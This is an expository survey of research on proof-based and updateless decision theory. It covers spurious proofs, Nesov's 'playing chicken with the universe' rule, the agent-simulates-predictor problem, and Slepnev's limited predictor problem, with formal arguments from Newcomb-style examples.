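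#### Looking for short proofs first

An obvious remedy is for the agent to look for short proofs first. In the two-bill case and in the four-line version of Newcomb's problem, the natural proofs are very short, so the agent would find them before any spurious ones.

However, this depends on the world program being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers a world program that pays 5 for one action and 10 for the other. If the program performs a long, pointless calculation before it pays the 10, the natural proof has to work through that calculation and becomes much longer. The spurious proof in favor of the 5 can ignore that branch and stays about the same length. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then take the 5. If the long branch pays 0 instead, the agent may take the right action for a spurious reason.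 Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs.

Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because an agent with damaged circuits would do other foolish things too. So it may go left every time, even if the right path is better. The agent can calculate an expected payoff for going right because the probability isn't zero, but that is the payoff of going right because of a malfunction, not by choice.

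### Acting against any proof about the action

Nesov's repair was to make the agent do whatever its system proves it won't do. He had put the rule into words by April 2011: “To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity”. In December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that his rule gave a much neater result in that setting. Slepnev then published the combined agent. It uses an oracle for some formal system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

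1. For each action a, ask whether S proves that A() is not a. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action.

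If S is sound, and strong enough to prove the two theorems from the world program, this agent one-boxes. The proof has four parts.

**S never rules out an action.** Suppose the agent checks two-boxing first. If S proved that A() is not 2, the agent would immediately return 2, making the proven statement false. S is sound, so it can't prove this, and the agent goes on to check one-boxing. For the same reason, S can't prove that A() is not 1, because the agent would then return 1. The agent therefore reaches step 2.

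S proves the intended payoffs, "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", from the world program's code, as in the table.

**S proves no other payoffs.** Suppose S also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". S could then prove that if A() = 1, U() is both 42 and 1,000,000, and therefore that A() is not 1. The first part rules this out. The same reasoning applies to any one-boxing payoff except $1,000,000 and any two-boxing payoff except $1,000.

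The agent one-boxes. In step 2, the only payoffs it can prove are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, whatever order it searches in, so in step 3 it returns 1. Omega's call to A() also returns 1, so the opaque box is full and U() = 1,000,000.

The agent never carries out the threat in step 1, but the threat guarantees that S has no proof about the action. Without one, S can't produce a spurious proof like the one in Benson-Tilsen's example.

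#### Why the agent has to take the action

One reader proposed a milder rule, under which the agent ignores any action that S proves it won't take and picks the best of the rest. Nesov objected that this lets S determine the action. If S proves that the agent will take some action, the agent takes it without comparing it with the alternatives.

Löb's theorem reveals an even worse problem with the proposal. The code of such an agent ensures that if S proves that A() is not 1, then A() is not 1. S can prove this about the code, so by Löb's theorem S proves that A() is not 1. By the same argument, S proves that A() is not 2. The agent therefore ignores both actions and has nothing to return.

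Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that gets the same protection without a separate first step. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves will lead to that payoff. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best payoff. The agent would then take that action or another one proved to lead to the same payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the agent looks for $1,001,000, finds no proof for either action, moves on to $1,000,000 and one-boxes.

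This works only when the agent is analyzing itself. Suppose the same procedure is used to advise a program that always returns "Low", where the payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". PA easily proves that the program won't return "Medium", and therefore that if it returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium". This leads to no contradiction, because the program returns "Low" regardless of the advice.

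Benson-Tilsen proves that an oracle agent that asks about payoffs in a known order needs something like Nesov's rule to do well however the world assigns payoffs to actions. The agent has to ask first about the highest possible payoff for every action, because any other order fails in some world. With this order, any false proof about its action would lead it to take that action, as in Nesov's rule.

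He finds this solution unsatisfying because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. He also doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would necessarily keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action with probability zero, but this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

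#### Cases the rule does not cover

The first step removes spurious proofs that depend on ruling an action out, but a misleading payoff can have a different source. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

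PA is consistent, so action 1 should pay 10, but PA proves that it pays 0. If the agent takes action 1, then PA has proved that action 1 pays 10. PA can confirm that this proof exists and that the agent therefore takes action 1. So PA proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 pays 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. PA never proves that the agent won't take action 1, so checking for such a proof would find nothing.

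Slepnev claimed only that his agent returns the action that S proves to be best, if S can prove a payoff for each action. It is easy to write worlds in which S can't, and there the agent gives up in step 2. He expected the agent to succeed roughly when the payoff depends only on the action it returns. He did not think a world that rewards one particular program for being that program was a useful test, because such a world can punish any decision theory.

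### What the proof needs from S

S can't prove that the agent one-boxes. If it could, S would prove that A() = 1 and therefore that A() is not 2. In step 1, the agent would find this second proof and two-box, so S would be unsound. The argument that the agent one-boxes assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove. If S is PA, ZFC can prove that PA is sound and therefore that the agent one-boxes.

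PA can prove the output of every ordinary program that halts, but this agent uses an oracle, so it is not an ordinary program. A proof in PA that traces the agent's run would have to include the oracle's answer that S does not prove A() ≠ 2. No finite search can establish that answer, and if S is PA, proving it would amount to proving PA's own consistency.

Slepnev first wrote that acting against a proof would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it shows only that S is unsound. Consistency alone is not enough for the agent to one-box. For example, let S be PA plus the false axiom that H, the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, halts. Suppose the agent first checks for a proof that A() is not 1. S proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that S is too. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, S proves that the first check succeeds and that A() = 1. But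 S is actually consistent, so it can't also prove that A() is not 1, and the first check finds nothing. The second check finds a proof that A() is not 2, which follows from A() = 1, and the agent two-boxes.

The argument doesn't require full soundness. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) wrote a similar agent as a formula of PA and spelled out all the proofs, assuming only that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. The system with the false axiom about H fails the corresponding condition because it proves its own inconsistency.

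### The rule without an oracle

No computer can have a provability oracle, so Nesov (2012) gives a finite version of the rule in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* and tries it on a predictor weaker than the agent. The finite agent lists proofs in order of length and has to avoid predicting its action only until it has decided.

Let L be a length sufficient for both intended proofs, that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to check all proofs of length up to L, so that after N steps it is certain to have found both payoffs. Before choosing, the agent runs its proof search for N steps, and if it finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action. If the proof system is sound, the agent finds no such proof, so it can't learn its action before it decides.

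The agent could still find a spurious proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" within N steps if the proof that A() is not 1 is too long to find in that time. Nesov prevents this by running the check for a larger number of steps, M. The spurious proof and the proof of the intended payoff each have length at most L. Combining them, with a few lines to show that 0 is not 1,000,000, gives a proof that A() is not 1, with a length slightly above 2L. M is large enough to cover all proofs of this length, so the agent would have found this one during the check and one-boxed. That would make the proved statement false, which can't happen if the system is sound. So the agent finds only the intended payoffs and one-boxes.

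The longer check takes a lot of computation. If the alphabet has k symbols, there are about k<sup>L</sup> strings of length L to try, and about k<sup>2L</sup> of length 2L. If the agent tries every string, M is at least roughly the square of N.

This agent is a program that halts, so writing out its run gives a PA proof that it one-boxes. But every such proof must be too long for the check to find. If a short one existed, the agent would find it, conclude that it wasn't going to two-box, and then two-box.

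Whoever builds the agent has to know L in advance, which brings back the kind of constant Slepnev wanted to remove. A commenter called endoself also pointed out that N is part of the agent's code, so raising N changes the agent, and a proof about the changed agent may be longer. L may then depend on N, and for some agents there may be no N large enough.

Nesov accepted that this could happen. It doesn't happen in the four-line world program, because the intended proofs don't depend on the code inside A() and so have the same length whatever numbers that code contains. He replied that, in general, the agent needs an L that remains an upper bound even after its code includes an M based on 2L. That is harder to guarantee if Omega runs a rewritten copy of the agent. A proof that the copy returns the same output may have to cover the code of both programs. If it also has to cover the M-step check,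 its length grows with M, so raising M to allow longer proofs would also make the required proofs longer.

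## 2011: the agent that can simulate its predictor

The proof-based agent one-boxes in the four-line world program because Omega's forecast is a call to A(), so the agent can prove that the forecast matches its own choice. This Omega needs enough computing power to run the agent. Suppose instead that Omega has far too little to do that but understands how the agent reasons, and that the agent has plenty of time to run Omega.

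Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* discusses several versions of Newcomb's problem, proposed this case in April 2010. Slepnev (2011) published it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem*, as a sample of the work on a small mailing list. It became known as "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. Drescher partly credited Wei Dai and others, who had noticed similar trouble in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

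### How a correct prediction leaves the agent with $1,000

The predictor in ASP relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent uses updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate the predictor in full detail. The rest follows in six steps:

1. The agent simulates Omega and learns what Omega has predicted.
2. The agent now gives that prediction a probability of 1, and it stays at 1 whichever action the agent considers.
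3. Two-boxing therefore looks better by $1,000, whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent will two-box.
4. Omega knows that the agent uses UDT and will simulate it. It can follow steps 1 to 3 without running the agent, because the agent two-boxes whatever the simulation shows.
5. Omega predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
6. The agent's simulation shows an empty box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

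Omega predicts the agent's choice correctly, and the agent simulates Omega correctly. The agent runs Omega, but Omega uses a short general argument about agents of this kind instead of running the agent, so the two programs don't get stuck simulating each other.

The agent goes wrong in step 2 because of its computing power. In the original problem, conditional probabilities favored one-boxing because the agent's choice was evidence about the contents of the box. Once the agent has worked out the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so the dominance argument applies again. Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, one that doesn't two-box here, as long as Omega can tell that it doesn't.

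A reader of Slepnev's post argued that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power, would fail in the same way as UDT. AIXI could easily work out whether the box was full and would then take both boxes, which Omega could easily foresee.

Another reader thought the problem contradicted itself, because Omega is supposed to foresee the agent's choice, yet the agent treats the prediction as the same whatever it chooses. Both can be true. Omega correctly predicts what the agent actually does. The agent, having found the box empty, also calculates that it would get $0 by one-boxing, but this describes a case that never happens, in which Omega would have been wrong. If the agent is making an error, it is to evaluate one-boxing by imagining a mistaken Omega.

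One critic said that Omega might as well be a rock, since its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it doesn't in the sense of "depend" that UDT then used, but he questioned whether an agent should use that sense when making decisions. UDT's answer is no evidence on that point.

### Seeing the prediction and calculating it

Drescher's *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if the simulated agent one-boxes. An agent that sees the million could take both boxes and get $1,000 more, but an agent inclined to do that never sees the million. UDT handles this version well because leaving the $1,000 behind is the better policy.

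An agent that can simulate Omega is in much the same position as one that can see into the box, except that it learns the contents by calculation. A UDT agent ignores its observations when it picks a policy, but it still uses whatever it can calculate.

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Drescher had doubted that the difference between learning a fact by calculation and learning it by observation means much. Suppose an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true. You could say you learned this by mathematics or by looking at a screen. Or suppose a predictor has simulated the whole universe and tells you that the laws of physics and the initial conditions lead to $1,000,000 being in this box. You can keep your eyes shut and still know, as a mathematical fact, that the money is there. A theory that sets observations aside but acts on calculations could then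 give different advice depending on how you learned the same fact.

One way to respond is to treat the calculated prediction as if it were an observation. The agent then has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Predictions that would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever Omega predicts | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever Omega predicts | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Do what Omega predicts | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
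| Do the opposite of what Omega predicts | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The last policy makes a correct prediction impossible, so the problem as stated excludes it. Of the others, only the first guarantees the million. A reader of the 2011 post proposed a policy close to the first, one-boxing while fully expecting the box to be empty. If the agent is built to do that, a correct Omega will have predicted it, and the simulation will show a full box.

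The proof-based agent can't adopt this policy, because it compares only actions. Once it has proved that the box is empty, it has also proved that one-boxing pays nothing.

### Slepnev's formal version

Slepnev also described a version of the problem in which both the agent and Omega search for proofs. The agent works like the one from 2010 and searches proofs up to length M. Omega searches only up to a much smaller length N, and fills or empties the box if it finds a proof of what the agent will do. But Omega has what the post calls an "epistemic advantage", an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

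With that axiom, Omega can prove that the agent will two-box:

1. The agent has time to trace Omega's entire run, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X. Omega doesn't need to know what X is.
2. The agent will therefore prove "A()=1 implies U()=X" and "A()=2 implies U()=X+1,000".
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. It must then have found another proof, which gives one-boxing a payoff higher than X.
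4. One-boxing can't pay two different amounts, so the agent's system also proves that A() is not 1.
5. But if the agent does return 1, writing out its run gives a proof that A() = 1. The agent's system would then be inconsistent.
6. Omega's axiom says that it is consistent, so the agent two-boxes.

This argument barely gets longer as M increases, because it doesn't follow the agent's search step by step. Omega can find the proof within its limit and leaves the box empty. X is therefore 0, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

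In the four-line program, the agent could prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. To prove it here, the agent would need some assurance that Omega's forecasts are right. Those forecasts rely on the axiom that the agent's system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, that system can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

One commenter called Omega's extra axiom unfair, because the agent can't have a matching one. If the agent's system S and Omega's system T each had an axiom stating that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. S can prove that if S contained a contradiction, T could verify the proof of it line by line. T would then contradict its own axiom about S, so T would be inconsistent too. But T's consistency is an axiom of S, so S can prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. The same argument works for T.

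Omega needs some such advantage to predict the choice. Suppose both programs used the same sound system with no extra axioms, and Omega found a proof that the agent two-boxes. The agent searches further than Omega, so it would find that proof too. It could then prove that one-boxing pays a billion dollars and would one-box, contradicting the assumption that the system is sound. A proof that the agent one-boxes would fail in the same way. So Omega finds no proof of either choice, as the same commenter pointed out.

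The outcome depends on what Omega does when it finds no proof, and another commenter complained that the problem didn't specify this. If Omega leaves the box empty by default, the agent discovers this and two-boxes for $1,000. If Omega fills the box by default, the agent discovers that, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, so being able to simulate Omega earns it an extra $1,000. The agent's computing power costs it the million only if Omega can foresee two-boxing or assumes it. A formal model from 2015 gives the two programs different standard axiom systems instead of the special axiom, and the agent loses there as well.

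### A game in which the weaker player wins

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar two-player problem and credits it to Slepnev. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything.

One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that it predicts very well. So the human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1. The human writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent writes 1 and gets $1.

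The agent has made the best possible reply, because the most it can get against any number m is 10 − m, and it gets that by writing 10 − m. The human's best plan is therefore to write the largest number that still leaves the agent something to gain. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing no matter what it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can do worse because it is better at predicting. The human's inability to simulate the agent gives the human something close to a first-mover advantage.

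Gram_Stone (2015), in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shrank the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3 and must add up to no more than 3. The interesting choices are then 1 and 2. In this table, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other player writes 1 | Other player writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Readers pointed out that this is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a better outcome whatever the other player does, but here the best reply to a 2 is a 1.

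The stronger player can end up with the smaller share even if it predicts imperfectly. Suppose that when the weaker player writes 2, the stronger player foresees this with probability p and writes 1, and otherwise writes 2. Writing 2 then earns the weaker player 2p dollars on average, while writing 1 guarantees $1, so the weaker player should write 2 whenever p is above 1/2.

Several readers thought the result only illustrated a familiar fact about commitment. A player who writes down a number, shows it to the other player and leaves the room gets the same result without any predictor. Similarly, a car with a rock on its gas pedal wins at Chicken against any driver who would rather not crash. The human in the game doesn't show anyone the number or make a binding promise, but the agent's ability to predict the number has the same effect.

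Another reader objected that the human must also be a perfect predictor, because the human correctly predicted the agent's reply. But the human did this by reasoning about how such agents behave in general, and couldn't predict what the agent would do in most other situations, while the agent can predict anything the human does. Slepnev commented that his 2011 post had made this distinction mathematically precise.

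ASP is better evidence of a fault in the agent's reasoning than this game is, because it isn't clear what the agent ought to do in the game. If it always wrote 9, it would do very well against a human who knew this and settled for 1, but it would get nothing against a human who had already written 9 or against another agent built the same way. The players are competing for the same $10, so one may have to give way. In ASP, Omega loses nothing by filling the box, and if Omega could predict that an agent would one-box, the agent would get the million.

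### Whether the problem is fair

A decision theory can do badly on a problem because the problem is unfair. Suppose Omega pays $1,000,000 to any agent that picks the alphabetically first option because it comes first, and nothing to an agent that picks it for any other reason. Careful reasoners would lose, but that wouldn't justify giving up careful reasoning in general. In 2019, Chris Leong asked whether Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) was also unfair. LessWrong's page on ASP lists the question with the main posts on the subject.

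Yudkowsky calls one kind of fair problem "decision-determined", meaning that the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide in other circumstances, and not on how it reaches those decisions. Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor is decision-determined, because Omega pays every one-boxer, whatever its reasons. The alphabet problem isn't, because two agents that choose the same option can receive different amounts.

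ASP with a weak Omega doesn't strictly qualify either. One program might return 1 immediately, while another performs a billion steps of obscure calculation and then returns 1. Omega can easily prove what the first will do, but it may find no proof about the second. If it assumes two-boxing when it finds no proof, it will leave the second program's box empty. Both programs one-box, but only the first gets $1,000,000.

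A commenter on the 2011 post made a similar objection, based on the difference between a strategy and a decision theory. A strategy turns observations into decisions, and the world turns a strategy into an outcome. A decision theory takes a description of the world and a set of preferences and produces a strategy. The commenter argued that Omega is part of the world and so should be able to examine only the agent's strategy, which makes ASP ill-posed because it also lets Omega examine the decision theory. This definition of fair problems is tidy, but it excludes any predictor that reads an agent's source code, since the code contains the whole procedure for choosing.

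ASP is worth taking seriously because a predictable one-boxer would do better in the same situation. If another program had the same computing power and faced the same boxes, but its code simply returned 1, Omega would foresee this and fill the box. The UDT agent is also predictable, but it gets less because Omega correctly foresees that it will two-box. Among agents that Omega predicts correctly, the payoff depends only on the choice. An agent that wants to win the alphabet prize has to reason alphabetically, but an agent in ASP can reason however it likes, as long as it one-boxes and Omega can tell that it will. The need to be predictable does restrict how the agent reasons, though much less than the alphabet rule does.

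A causal decision theorist won't find this persuasive. *Poor one-boxers* restates the familiar reply that one-boxers end up richer because of how the problem is set up. Someone who already favored two-boxing in Newcomb's problem can say that the UDT agent chooses correctly in ASP. ASP is awkward mainly for people who adopted UDT because it one-boxes.

Every decision theory loses on some problem, but defenders of UDT can't use that to excuse this loss. For any decision theory, Omega could simulate an agent that uses the theory and penalize anyone who makes the same choice. This problem is decision-determined, because the payoff depends only on the choice, yet an agent using that theory always loses. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the difficulty in general, because Omega can work out the agent's probabilities and design a problem that penalizes those. A comment under *Identity and quining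 in UDT* concludes that demanding a decision algorithm that never loses is pointless, and that the standard for a good one has to be more generous.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* asks whether problems built around a simulated agent of one particular theory are unfair in any sense that Newcomb's problem isn't. One difference is that such problems single out a theory, while Omega in ASP tries to predict whichever agent it faces and applies the same rule to all of them. The UDT agent could therefore get the million by choosing differently in a way that Omega could foresee.

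A reader of Slepnev's post wondered whether the agent could discover this for itself, by proving that relying on any proof longer than N leads to a payoff of only $1,000 and then choosing on the basis of a shorter one. The agent could find such a proof, but its design gives it no way to act on the result. Finding the long proof that the box is empty does harm only if the agent uses it, and Slepnev's agent always uses the highest payoff it has proved.

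## 2012: deciding early enough to be predicted

The agent in Slepnev's formal version of ASP loses the million because it keeps searching until it finds a long proof of what is in the box, and acts on it. In March 2012, Nesov and Slepnev each looked at agents that decide before finding such a proof. If an agent has a trillion steps available but decides after a thousand, Omega only has to follow those thousand.

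### Dai's earlier examples

Dai had sent a problem of this kind to the decision theory mailing list in April 2010, and he later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Omega runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10<sup>100</sup> steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has returned "one-box" by then. The agent has 10<sup>200</sup> steps to decide. If it uses most of them, the opaque box will be empty even if it one-boxes.

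Dai paired this with a problem that rewards the opposite behavior. Omega lets the agent choose one of a million boxes. Omega has spent 10<sup>100</sup> steps predicting the choice, using any shortcuts it could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to take. The agent can run for 10<sup>50</sup> more steps than Omega did, a tiny fraction of Omega's total. The agent does best if its choice depends on a calculation that Omega can't shorten. Dai concluded that the predictability of a computation can matter as much as the choice it leads to.

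In January 2011, Dai sketched a theory called UDT2 that would take this into account. His main example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT agents, one of which has 10<sup>100</sup> steps and the other vastly more. The faster agent will probably simulate the slower one and prove what it does. The slower agent's choice then looks fixed, so the faster one defects. He thought both agents should instead turn themselves into a program K, which simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both of them become K before a deadline. If the faster agent works out that the slower one will become K, it can also prove that missing the deadline would make the slower one defect, so it has a reason to become K in time.

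A UDT2 agent chooses which program to become and when to do so. It interrupts its reasoning at regular intervals and compares the programs it could become at that moment. One of them keeps thinking until the next interruption, so the agent weighs the effects of further thought as it would any other option's. Dai believed UDT2 solved ASP and both of his Newcomb variants, but he left out the details. The theory also relied on a "math intuition module" to estimate the consequences of each change, and he didn't say how it would work. When he reposted the idea, he said he was no longer very happy with it.

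### The limited predictor problem

Slepnev turned Dai's Newcomb variant with the simulation into a general problem and gave Dai much of the credit for the results. In the limited predictor problem, or LPP, Omega runs the agent for N steps. If the agent finishes in that time, Omega predicts whatever it returned. If it doesn't, Omega assumes that it will two-box. As a world program, this is:

```
def U():
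    forecast = run(A, N)    # no result if A needs more than N steps
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The payoff depends on the agent's action and on how long it takes:

| | Agent finishes within N steps | Agent takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that takes more than N steps to choose gets nothing if it one-boxes, so the best it can do is two-box for $1,000. Simulating Omega takes at least N steps, so an agent that does this before choosing learns the prediction only after Omega's N-step deadline has passed.

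The program "return 1" wins the million, but Slepnev wanted an agent that works out its choice from the world program. The agent should still succeed if someone swaps the meanings of actions 1 and 2, or if its copy in the world program contains extra spaces and comments. N also has to be large enough for the agent to read the problem. Slepnev had hoped to write one program that would succeed for every N above some minimum. An imaginary agent with a provability oracle nearly does this, but an ordinary agent that searches for proofs does not.

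### An agent with an oracle

The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the LPP for large enough N, if Omega can run it with its oracle calls included. The agent's own running time is short because the oracle does the hard computation and answers each question in one step. If the agent considers only the three payoffs in the table, it needs at most two questions to check whether its proof system S rules out either action, and then at most six more to find which payoff follows from each action.

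Each question must quote the world program, including N, but copying a number takes time proportional to its number of digits. A 1,000-bit N adds a few thousand steps to the agent's running time, though N may be close to 2<sup>1000</sup>. The code limits the running time whatever the oracle answers, so S can prove that limit without knowing the answers.

If N is above the limit, S can prove that Omega's run finishes with the same result as A(). S can then prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, just as in the four-line world program. The rest of the earlier argument applies here, so if S is sound, the agent one-boxes.

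This Omega can take only a few steps and still needs the oracle to run the agent. The result shows that quick decisions make an agent predictable, but not that an ordinary program can decide quickly enough.

### Why proof search is too slow for most N

An agent without an oracle has to find its proofs itself. It could go through every string in order of length and check whether each one is a proof of something useful. Slepnev found that this fails for most values of N, however large.

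This is because most numbers have no short definition. There are 2<sup>999</sup> numbers with exactly 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> definitions shorter than 990 bits, so at most one in 512 of these numbers has a definition that short. A number is algorithmically random if it has no definition much shorter than its own digits.

Suppose N is one of the random 1,000-bit numbers:

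1. Omega stops after N steps, so its code has to define N. That takes at least 990 bits.
2. A proof about the payoff has to quote the world program, which contains Omega's code and much else. The proof is therefore at least 1,000 bits long.
3. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> − 1 binary strings shorter than 1,000 bits, and the agent tries all of them before it reaches a useful proof.
4. N has 1,000 bits, so it is at most 2<sup>1000</sup> − 1. The agent has used up N steps before it finds the proof, and Omega leaves the box empty.

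A larger random N doesn't help. One more bit roughly doubles the time that Omega allows, but it also doubles the number of strings to try.

An agent that knew what to write could write the proof out in far fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. A programmer could give it a template for proofs about the LPP and let it fill in N. But that agent would only succeed in worlds its programmer had foreseen, and "return 1" has much the same fault. The obstacle is specific to exhaustive search, and Slepnev's result doesn't rule out a cleverer general method.

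### An agent that tracks its own running time

Some huge numbers do have short definitions, and for those Slepnev found an ordinary program that succeeds. He adapted the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which chooses its own maximum proof length:

1. It goes through proofs in order of length until it has found a payoff for every action. L is the length of the longest proof it needed.
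2. It searches all proofs up to a much greater length f(L), such as 10<sup>L</sup>, for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Nesov's finite agent needed a programmer to know the length of the intended proofs in advance. This agent bases the length of its check on what it has already found. If it found a spurious payoff for an action in step 1, the intended proof would usually be short enough for the much longer search in step 2 to find. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent doesn't take that action, so the agent would take it. This is impossible if the proof system is sound. The argument fails only if the spurious proof is at least exponentially shorter than the intended one.

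For the LPP, Slepnev added the agent's running time to the statements it tries to prove. The agent looks for proofs of this form:

*If A()=a, and A() finishes within g(L) steps, then U()=u.*

Here g(L) is an upper limit on the agent's total running time if its first search ends at length L. If A() = 1 and finishes within g(L) steps, and g(L) is less than N, then Omega's run finishes too, so Omega predicts one-boxing and U() = 1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 because Omega predicts two-boxing whether or not a two-boxing agent finishes in time.

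The agent makes both assumptions true by taking the action and by stopping its search once it has the proofs, which lets it finish in time. The original proof-based agent could make "A()=1" true by returning 1, and this one controls a fact about its running time in the same way.

#### How large N has to be

The value of g(L) depends mostly on the check in step 2. If the proof system's alphabet has k symbols, step 1 tries about k<sup>L</sup> strings. When f(L) is 10<sup>L</sup>, step 2 tries about k<sup>10<sup>L</sup></sup> strings, of length up to 10<sup>L</sup>. The limit is therefore doubly exponential in L. With ten symbols, increasing L from 3 to 4 raises the limit from about 10<sup>1,000</sup> steps to about 10<sup>10,000</sup>.

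The agent is certain to succeed if N is greater than g(L), where L is the length of the intended proof. That proof has to quote the definition of N, so N must be far larger than the length of its definition. Slepnev's example was a number defined with triple exponentials or an even more compact notation. If the intended proof has 10,000 symbols, g(L) is about k<sup>10<sup>10,000</sup></sup>. If Omega's code defines N as 10^(10^(10^5)), N is 10<sup>10<sup>100,000</sup></sup>, which is larger than g(L) for any ordinary alphabet. This definition takes only 14 characters, though N has too many digits for any computer to store.

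No computer could complete the agent's search either. It decides early only in comparison with N.

A reader asked why f(L) has to grow so quickly, and Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. He had chosen 10<sup>L</sup> mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about. The shorter check would reduce g(L) to the order of k<sup>L</sup>, so the agent could handle a much smaller N if N had a short definition. The agent would still be too slow for a random N, because step 1 alone would take too long.

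#### Why the agent mentions its running time

Another reader doubted that the condition about running time had any effect. If the agent finishes within N steps, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 whether or not the statement includes that condition, so perhaps the agent could look for the plain statement "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" instead.

The plain statement is true, but its proof has to establish that the agent finishes in time. The agent finishes only once it has found proofs of the payoffs, so the proof must show that short proofs of the payoffs exist. The agent may be able to prove a statement easily without having a short proof that it will do so. The reader accepted that a short proof of the plain statement was not obvious. Slepnev had shown only that the added condition makes the proof easier, not that the plain statement has no short proof.

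Slepnev thought the idea could apply much more widely. A program might choose the running time that gives the best payoff, deliberately waste time, or arrange to run for an even number of steps. It could control its memory use in the same way. In the LPP, the agent only has to be quick enough, because returning the same action sooner never lowers the payoff.

Dai's problem with the million boxes has no such guarantee. In that problem, deciding sooner could make the agent easier to predict and so cost it the money.

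### Nesov's proposal for ASP

In ASP, Omega reasons about the agent without running it, so the agent's speed doesn't directly determine the forecast. Twelve days before Slepnev published the LPP, Nesov suggested how deciding early might still help. He had already stopped agents from predicting their own actions too soon, and he now proposed that the agent should also avoid predicting Omega. The forecast could then still differ between the two actions the agent was comparing.

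He changed both programs:

- Omega looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, with whatever computing power it has. If it finds none, it assumes two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
- The agent searches for a proof that Omega expects one-boxing, but only for its first M steps. If it finds one, it two-boxes.

Under these rules, Omega fills the box only if it has proved that the agent one-boxes. If Omega's proof system is sound, the agent does one-box in that case. If the agent proved within M steps that Omega expects one-boxing, the agent would two-box, and Omega would have falsely proved that it one-boxes. So if both systems are sound, the agent finds no such proof within M steps.

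Nesov hoped that the agent could still prove "if A()=1, then Omega expects one-boxing". It would then learn that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 without learning whether the box is full. He pointed to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents can cooperate by proving similar statements. An agent needs to prove that its own cooperation implies the other player's, but it doesn't need to know in advance that either will cooperate.

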